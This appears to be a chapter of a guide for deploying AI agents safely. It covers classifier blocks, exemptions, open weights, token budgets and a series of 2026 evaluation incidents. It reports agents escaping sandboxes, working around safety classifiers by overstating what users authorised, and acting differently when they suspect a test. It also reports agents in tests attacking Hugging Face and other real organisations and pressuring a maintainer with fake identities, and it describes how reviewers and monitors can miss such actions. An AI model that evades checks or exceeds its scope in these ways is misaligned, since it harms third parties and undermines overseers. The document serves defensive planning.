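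Instructions in the harness can also work as a safeguard. In tests of single harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did better when given the safety instructions from Anthropic's own chat product. Deployers who build a harness from scratch have to write such instructions themselves.

### Wrongly blocked requests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected the safeguards to catch some harmless requests and reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Even at a low rate, nearly all blocks can fall on people with good intentions. If 10 of 100,000 sessions are malicious and the classifiers step in during 4% of all sessions, at least 3,990 of the 4,000 affected sessions belong to people who meant no harm.

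Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks:

- With Fable 5.1, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards.
- The newer biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than those at Fable 5's launch.
- In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

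Anthropic presents the improvement in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards as a reduction in false positives (harmless content that the system flags). But part of the improvement came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Anthropic had blocked those requests on purpose, so they were not false positives. The company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks cannot confirm this, because a classifier that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests.

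The *System Card* says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at cyberattacks than earlier models, and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless work. The wider margin should barely affect the invoice agent, which never works with biology or exploits, but a security company could lose much of the model's value.

### Why a misuse safeguard may not stop the agent itself

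Fable's additional safeguards target bad actors who want help with, for example, a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. An agent can exceed its task without doing anything of that kind. If the invoice agent uses a forgotten key to look up a delivery, nobody has asked for anything harmful, and the tool call looks like an ordinary database query, so a cyber classifier is unlikely to block it. The company's own rules determine whether the agent was allowed to use that key, and the developer's classifier probably has no access to those rules.

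A model's resistance to misuse and its respect for limits can also change in opposite directions. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. A deployer therefore cannot infer how well a model will stay within its task from how often it refuses dangerous requests.

Anthropic measured the second property in more than 1,800 scenarios with a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. All three have the looser misuse safeguards, so the improvement presumably comes from the models rather than from stricter screening. But the 5.2 models said more often than other recent Claude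 models that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

An agent may treat a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing its work. Anthropic's internal monitoring found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In all of them, the model was trying to complete the user's task.

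The two kinds of protection overlap. A classifier that blocks exploits may stop an agent that decides on its own to write one, because the code looks the same whoever had the idea. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the general-release safeguards were off when Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test in July 2026. Those safeguards might have blocked some steps, but they would be a poor substitute for limits on where the agent could connect.

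### What exemptions gain and what they shift

Defenders need to do many of the things that attackers do. A security team may have to write an exploit to learn whether a flaw is dangerous, and a classifier that sees only the code cannot distinguish it from an attacker's. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about its earlier program for selected defenders, describes making safeguards both strong and precise enough for cybersecurity as a major challenge. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates across the leading models.

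Delay can do harm too. OpenAI argues in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders should have the strongest tools before attackers use AI at scale. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that partners in the program had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws with Mythos Preview by June. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws the same teams would have found with ordinary safeguards on. Still, if even a modest share depended on the looser settings, refusing all exemptions would have left serious vulnerabilities open.

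Evaluators need exemptions for a different reason. If a classifier blocks their test, they can't learn what the model could do if the classifier failed. They get access only if the developer agrees. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had for the first time been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did METR and another outside group.

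The case against exemptions is that they remove a check that works even when the deployer makes a mistake. Suppose a testing firm has an agent attack a client's server, and the agent moves on to someone else's server. Under general-release safeguards, the classifier would probably have blocked the exploit whatever its target. With the exemption, the firm has to rely on its network rules to keep the agent away from the wrong server.

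Anthropic's conditions for Red Team Access reflect this shift, since they include limits on outgoing traffic and prior authorisation of each test. Anthropic can enforce some conditions through software. For example, a workspace in its console stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. For other conditions, such as background checks, the customer attests that it complies. Neither kind of check shows whether the network rules cover the right addresses on the day of a test, so the customer should test those rules before starting the agent.

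### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer's classifiers, monitoring and account checks do not come with the weights, so the deployer would have to set up equivalents. The model's trained refusals do come with the weights, but the deployer can weaken them by training the model further. A licence may forbid this, which gives the developer a legal claim but no technical means of stopping it.

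Publishing a model is also hard to reverse. When the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to both until the government lifted the controls. A developer can suspend access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people hold. If the developer later discovers a dangerous weakness, it can publish a corrected version, but each deployer decides whether to install it.

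The same independence is the main argument for open weights. Evaluators can test the model without asking permission, defenders can study attacks without a classifier interrupting them, and a company can keep its confidential data on its own machines. No supplier can withdraw the model halfway through a project. Careless deployers get these benefits too, as do people whom no vetting program would admit.

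Keeping weights private does not fully prevent this loss of control, because others can distill a capable model by training another model on its outputs, often collected through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic warns that the resulting capabilities can spread without adequate safeguards, and it has made its models' reasoning harder to extract. It also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

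If the invoice company switched to an open model, it would have to decide whether to screen requests and who would review any flagged requests. The payment limits in its accounting system would work as before.

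## Compute: how long and how hard an agent can try

A payment limit stops the invoice agent from paying too much, but the agent could still work all night on one invoice that doesn't match. To prevent that, the company has to limit inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. Deployers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

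### What a deployer sets

| Setting | What it limits | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | All the text the agent may process before the harness stops it | 300,000 tokens per invoice |
| Time limit | How long a run may last by the clock | Ten minutes per invoice |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through in writing before each step | Low for a routine match, high for a dispute |
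| Number of attempts | How often the agent may start again | Two tries, then the clerk takes over |
| Number of agents | How many copies work at once | One normally, three at the end of the month |

Agents process more tokens than they write, because the harness resends the history to the model in every round. If the history averages 15,000 tokens and an invoice takes six rounds, the agent processes about 90,000 tokens per invoice, even if it writes only 2,000. At 200 invoices a day, that comes to 18 million. Runs of many millions of tokens can still be fairly cheap, because developers charge less for text the model has recently processed.

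An agent's tools also affect how much compute it needs. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which government AI institutes took away an agent's Python tool during a set of hacking puzzles. The two anonymous models often worked around this, for instance by running Python from the command line, but token use rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. A token budget that suits an agent may therefore be much too small once the deployer removes a tool.

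### Several attempts at one task

A deployer can use a compute budget for one long run, in which the agent builds on its earlier work, or for several separate attempts. If each of k attempts independently succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. This assumption fails when attempts share a cause of failure. For example, if a purchase order is missing from the accounting system, all five attempts to match the invoice will probably fail. At the extreme, a model with a 30% success rate might solve the same 30 tasks out of 100 every time and never solve the other 70, in which case five attempts still solve only 30. Real models fall between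 this extreme and full independence. On one set of 79 puzzles in the joint exercise, one model solved 39 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 45. For the remaining puzzles, repetition made no difference.

Somebody also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A hacking puzzle ends with a secret code that proves the agent has solved it, but if five attempts match an invoice to three different deliveries, the clerk has to work out which match is right. The attempts must also have no lasting effects, or five tries at paying a supplier could produce five payments.

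### The June 2026 study

The broadest evidence on larger budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, although only two models were tested on all seven. The main experiment ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Results for the other two, which test hacking, came from data AISI had collected earlier. Each model attempted each task five separate times, with a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark.

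The harness summarised old material when the history grew too long. In the main experiment, it let the agent submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved, while in the other it learned whether the answer was correct. A separate model ended the run if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

The table shows the six models' average gain when the budget rose from the most that published tests typically allow to AISI's limit.

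| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

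The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means each model solved fewer than two extra problems on average. On the short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains in the table are small because published tests of these benchmarks already allow up to 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, so most of the improvement comes before the table's starting point.

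A deployer would probably see smaller gains than McFadyen and colleagues did. They counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

Feedback also made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. A programming agent can often get this kind of feedback by running tests. The invoice agent can check a total against a purchase order, but it has no comparable way to find out whether a supplier's freight charge is justified.

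Newer models generally benefited more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, though they did not always use fewer tokens.

### One deep run or ten shallow ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short runs raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. On the other three benchmarks, which require many steps with tools, the gain was 3 to 6 points, and short runs helped only when the total budget was large enough for each run to make real progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run.

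But a very long run eventually becomes inefficient. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space or making a program run faster. These problems have no final answer, so the researchers could track each agent's best solution throughout the run.

Independent attempts served as the baseline for judging the agents' progress. Suppose one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, and each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best. The side with ten then wins with odds of 10 to 1. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, those odds correspond to a lead of 400 points. Making more independent attempts therefore adds 400 points each time the budget grows tenfold.

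Several of the agents gained faster than this early in a run, presumably because they could build on their own work, but all four gained more slowly with the largest budgets. The problems still had room for improvement, since the best human contestants in similar programming contests kept improving for days.

On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points (odds of about 4.6 to 1) and ten short sessions by 355 points (almost 8 to 1). A deployer with a large token budget may therefore do best with a few fairly long sessions, though the right number depends on the task.

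### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test.

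The horizon depends heavily on the token budget. According to AISI's July summary, the 80% horizon for the most capable models on short cybersecurity tasks was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be advancing. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

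The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI published its earlier post on time horizons, the longest task in the test took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. AISI also said in that post that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon at all.

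A web page summarising another study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports a similar effect. The 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the testers reran only its failed tasks, with a budget of 10 million tokens. This also gave the model a second chance at each failed task, so the larger budget may not account for the whole increase.

AISI has also tested agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many connected steps. Its March 2026 paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, covers seven models on two ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. In the best run, an agent completed 22 of the 32 steps on a range called The Last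 Ones.

Later models finished that range, but none that AISI tested could do so with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even with larger budgets, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in only 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI now estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from 14 in the March study, so these human times are rough.

### How token needs grow with the length of a task

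In its July summary, AISI compares how long tasks take people with how many tokens agents use to complete them. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, it took the successful run with the fewest tokens, whichever agent produced it. Token use rose in proportion to human time raised to an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. This means that a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 times as many tokens at an exponent of 0.7, and twice as many at 1.0.

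AISI illustrates this with a rule of thumb that an agent uses thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for week-long work. These figures do not fit the exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so that exponent would make an hour-long task use between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. The rule of thumb has it using about 1,000 times as many, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. The mismatch is even larger over the whole range, because a 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute but token use rises about a million times.

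Two other studies found exponents closer to AISI's than to the 1.7 implied by its rule of thumb. *Think Fast* (2026) compared models and found that a tenfold longer time horizon went with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, an exponent of about 1.2. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used mathematical programming puzzles and found an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4. Both studies measured somewhat different things from AISI.

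The exponent therefore seems the better guide, although AISI has not yet published the work behind it. A budget set directly from the exponent would still be too low for an agent that has to succeed regularly, because the exponent is based on the least compute any agent needed to succeed.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why an agent may use more tokens. The first is that a longer task takes more work, as it would for a person, so the agent's cost can remain a constant fraction of the human cost. The second is that the agent uses more tokens on the same task to get a better result, and the returns from this eventually shrink. If the invoice agent uses ten times as many tokens on a contract dispute as on an ordinary invoice, it may be working efficiently, but if it uses ten times as many on another ordinary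 invoice, it has probably run into trouble.

### Where more compute did not help

On HealthBench, all six models in the June study stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The models had no tools on this benchmark and could not test their medical advice. They did produce better answers when given ten separate attempts, but the benchmark's own grader picked the best one. A deployer would need a doctor or some other reliable judge to do the same.

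In the joint testing exercise, published in January 2026, an anonymous model, Model E, reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, a set of hard hacking challenges. But doubling the limit to 5 million barely improved its success rate. In more than half of the runs whose transcripts Seah and colleagues analysed, the model had written nearly the same reasoning twice in a row. It also often stuck to plans that had failed. A deployer whose agent keeps running out of tokens should therefore read the logs before raising the limit.

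Model E may be older than the models that use large budgets well. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra budget rarely changed results until about November 2025, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

*Beyond Success Rate*, a cost study (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026), compared AI agents' performance on attacking and defensive tasks. The attacking tasks came from Cybench. In the defensive tasks, agents searched a company's security logs to reconstruct two past attacks. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 spend more than $0.80 per task raised its Cybench score by 18.8 percentage points but its defensive score by only 2.6. When DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap doubled from $2.10 to $4.20 per defensive question, its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%.

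The DeepSeek result is weak evidence that defensive work in general doesn't benefit from more compute. The agent spent an average of less than $0.50 per question under both caps, so the higher cap can have affected only a few questions. Some runs also ended at a separate limit of 250 messages. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the same defensive questions when it could spend more than $0.80. The study does suggest that an agent searching the wrong logs gains little from searching more of them.

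### The price of a long run

Long runs are cheap compared with the human work they might replace. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The estimates for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were $46 and $1.19. AISI based its estimates on the developers' advertised prices but used other providers for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

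Price per token is a poor guide to what a run achieves. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. But on easier tasks, which DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

An $85 spending cap allows one 100-million-token run with Opus or about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A deployer that switches to a cheaper model without lowering its cap therefore lets its agents do far more unsupervised work.

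More recent runs are longer still. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far, a well-defended network with no planted route for an attacker. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network. A router error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

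The cost of a run can vary a lot, even with the same model and task. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A deployer who sets the budget at the cost of one lucky run will cut off most of the others.

A deployer can choose a budget by comparing the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose runs costing $1 succeed 5% of the time, runs costing $5 succeed 50% of the time and runs costing $20 succeed 60% of the time. The cost per success is then $20, $10 and about $33, so the middle budget is the best value. AISI and the security firm Irregular found this pattern on difficult hacking tasks. Very small budgets produce few successes, and very large ones mostly prolong runs that have already gone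 wrong.

### Many agents at once

Running several agents in parallel saves time when the work divides easily. If one agent needs ten hours to check a year's invoices, ten agents might finish in one. The token cost stays about the same, but any supervisor has a tenth of the time to notice a problem. A limit of one hour per agent would stop the single agent about a tenth of the way through but let the ten agents finish, so the limit is a poor guide to how much work gets done.

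Using more agents can also increase the largest possible loss. If ten invoice agents can each make 25 payments an hour, together they can make 250, unless the accounting system enforces one limit for the whole group. Token budgets need a shared limit too, particularly where an agent can start helpers. Very large groups already exist, such as the roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

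### What a budget cap can control

A budget cap limits how long an agent works before someone has to step in. The agent uses about 90,000 tokens on an ordinary invoice, so a cap of 300,000 is enough for a moderately difficult one. When the agent reaches the cap, the harness hands the invoice to the clerk. Without the cap, an agent that got stuck, as Model E did, could repeat the same search for hours.

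A low cap may also prevent long, complicated misuse of the agent. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an attacker who hijacked the invoice agent would be unlikely to get through a similar network on 300,000. This protection will weaken if newer models need fewer tokens, as they did on four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured token use.

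But the cap does not restrict which actions the agent takes while it has tokens left. Paying the wrong supplier takes a single tool call, and so does deleting a folder. A wrong payment uses the same number of tokens as a correct one, so a budget large enough for the agent to do its job is also large enough for it to make an expensive mistake. Only permissions, approvals and checks in the accounting system can prevent such mistakes.

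Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If the invoice agent runs out of tokens after entering a payment but before marking the invoice as paid, the next run may pay it again. The harness should stop the agent only between complete steps, or at least record which steps it finished. In the cost study, the agents did not know their budgets, so they could not have planned for running out.

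A cap on each run also does little to limit total compute if the harness restarts the agent. Liu and colleagues deliberately resumed the same session when an agent quit before using its 100 million tokens. An automatic retry in a company's software could have the same effect, so the company needs a daily limit as well as a limit per run. For a company whose invoices normally take 18 million tokens a day, a daily limit of 25 million would leave room for some difficult cases and still stop a runaway agent the same day.

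### Testing at the budget the agent will have

A test with a small budget may greatly underestimate what an agent can do with a larger one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. The blogger joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that on one machine-learning benchmark, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. METR (2026) notes that a score at a fixed level of spending is an unsatisfactory measure if performance is still rising at that level.

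This can mislead a deployer about risk as well as usefulness. Suppose the company tests whether its agent can get out of a sandbox, allows 2 million tokens per attempt and sees no escapes. If it later gives the agent 50 million tokens for a year-end review, the earlier result is much weaker evidence that the agent can't escape than the company may think. The company should test at the largest budget it plans to allow, or at several budgets to see whether the success rate is still climbing. AISI now does the latter in its evaluations.

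The number of test runs matters too, because the formula for repeated attempts also applies to mistakes. If the agent has a 1% chance of a serious error on each invoice, and the errors are independent, a test of 30 invoices has only a 26% chance of revealing one. If the company then processes 200 invoices a day, it has an 87% chance of at least one serious error on the first day.

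## What happened in 2026 when several limits were loosened together

People who test an agent's hacking ability usually give it powerful tools, plenty of compute and fewer safeguards than customers get, to find out the most the model can do. In 2026, several of these tests affected real companies and people. In each case below, agents went beyond the bounds their deployers had intended. Some deployers published detailed accounts of their settings, which give an idea of what can happen when several limits are loosened at once.

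### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can write a working exploit. During the tests, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

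Agents in the test environment had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. They had no direct internet access and were supposed to get packages from a server inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks, and the agents ran without the instructions and automatic review of risky tool calls that OpenAI uses in its products. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than those products allow. This left the sandbox and its network rules as the main limits, and both relied on software with undiscovered flaws.

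Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not meant to provide. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. According to OpenAI, the attacking agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

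METR's counts are estimates. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, although they describe those agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. No model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, though some of these may be very hard rather than impossible. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their channel came from this group, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

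OpenAI's training also played a part, because it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing their surroundings. Both behaviors became more common during training that contributed to the research model. A deployer that only rented such a model could not have changed this and might not have known about it.

The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, but METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without accessing Hugging Face.

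### An early alert that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other cases of agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

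The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected package server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after another alert. That was 12 days after agents reached the internet and 23 days after the June alert.

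The monitoring detected something wrong in June, but people let the tests continue, so it couldn't limit the damage. The invoice agent's largest possible loss likewise depends on when somebody stops the agent, which may be long after the first alert. A deployer can shorten that delay by deciding in advance which alerts will stop a run automatically.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have worked?

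OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. Its evidence covers classifiers, automatic review and the harness, and is stronger for some of these than for others.

The classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe. But the assigned task in ExploitGym is to write exploits, so a classifier that blocks exploits would also block the assigned work, and might have prevented the attack by making the test impossible. A security firm with an exemption would need a classifier that can detect when an agent leaves its permitted scope, and flagging exploits doesn't show that ability.

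The automatic review is more relevant. In this mode of OpenAI's Codex product, a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. When OpenAI applied it to recorded runs from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. However, the recordings can't show what the agents would have done after a block, and these agents were already persistent in getting around obstacles. If the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous actions and a group of agents attempted 50, about five would still get through.

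After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the production harness and its instructions, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler instructions used in research. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report attributes the improvement to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another.

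Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a very large test. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, about 20 of 20,000 agents would still attack other systems. METR did not check any of OpenAI's claims about its safeguards, which were outside the scope of its investigation. The safeguards would plausibly have detected the attack, but the evidence that they would have prevented it is much weaker.

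### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AISI had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

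AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. No agent escaped from the sandbox. This open access alone allowed them to contact outsiders. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted it, and considered the attacks unsurprising given that the classifiers were also off. AISI did use detailed network controls in its other evaluations.

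AISI writes that it disabled the developers' cyber classifiers for the exercise as a whole. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) likewise reports that they were off for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's count of unsanctioned actions by model mentions disabled classifiers only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which can give the impression that Mythos 5 still had them.

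According to OpenAI's own account of the case, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not allowed to attack, but it did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain why agents went out of scope, because some did so in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also cites the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and the lack of monitoring designed for the evaluation.

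AISI's general security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of that. But the timeline of the most serious run, which Willison reproduces, extends to 34.5 hours. AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block actions, and will require a reason for internet access instead of granting it by default.

### Misconfigured and impossible tests

Anthropic also found that its models had attacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports the first three cases, which involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A fourth emerged in September. Anthropic later traced all four to evaluations built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet.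 The usual cyber safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests.

The agents therefore had more access in practice than Anthropic had meant to grant. The false instructions also make the models' behaviour hard to interpret, because a model told that everything is simulated may attack a real company while trying to do exactly what the tester asked. Anthropic later searched its transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no other cases of comparable severity.

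OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, the security firm that tests its models. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack.

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. The task was to find official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The Russian site AndreyEx (2026), citing BleepingComputer, reports that about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website for confidential information. Epoch AI counted 36,411 requests in three hours to a test page it had set up for the agents. When the researchers moved the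 experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one.

Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Nobody told the agents to attack the site, but they were ordered never to give up. Most deployers take it for granted that an agent can report failure and stop, and the order removed that limit.

| | OpenAI, July | AISI, July | Anthropic, four incidents | Trajectory Labs, October |
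|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Command line, Python, browser, package installer | Virtual machine, plus any tools the agents downloaded | Tools for a hacking test | Tools that could reach websites |
| Network | No direct internet access | Open internet, by choice | Open internet, by mistake | Live website, later a local copy |
| Safeguards | Classifiers, production instructions and automatic review off | Developers' cyber classifiers off | Usual cyber safeguards off | — |
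| Compute | Tens of thousands of agents, some with very large reasoning budgets | 122 runs, one with a timeline of 34.5 hours | — | About 40 agents with orders never to stop |
| Monitoring | Raised early alerts, but tests continued | General security monitoring only | Later search of transcripts | Epoch AI noticed the activity |
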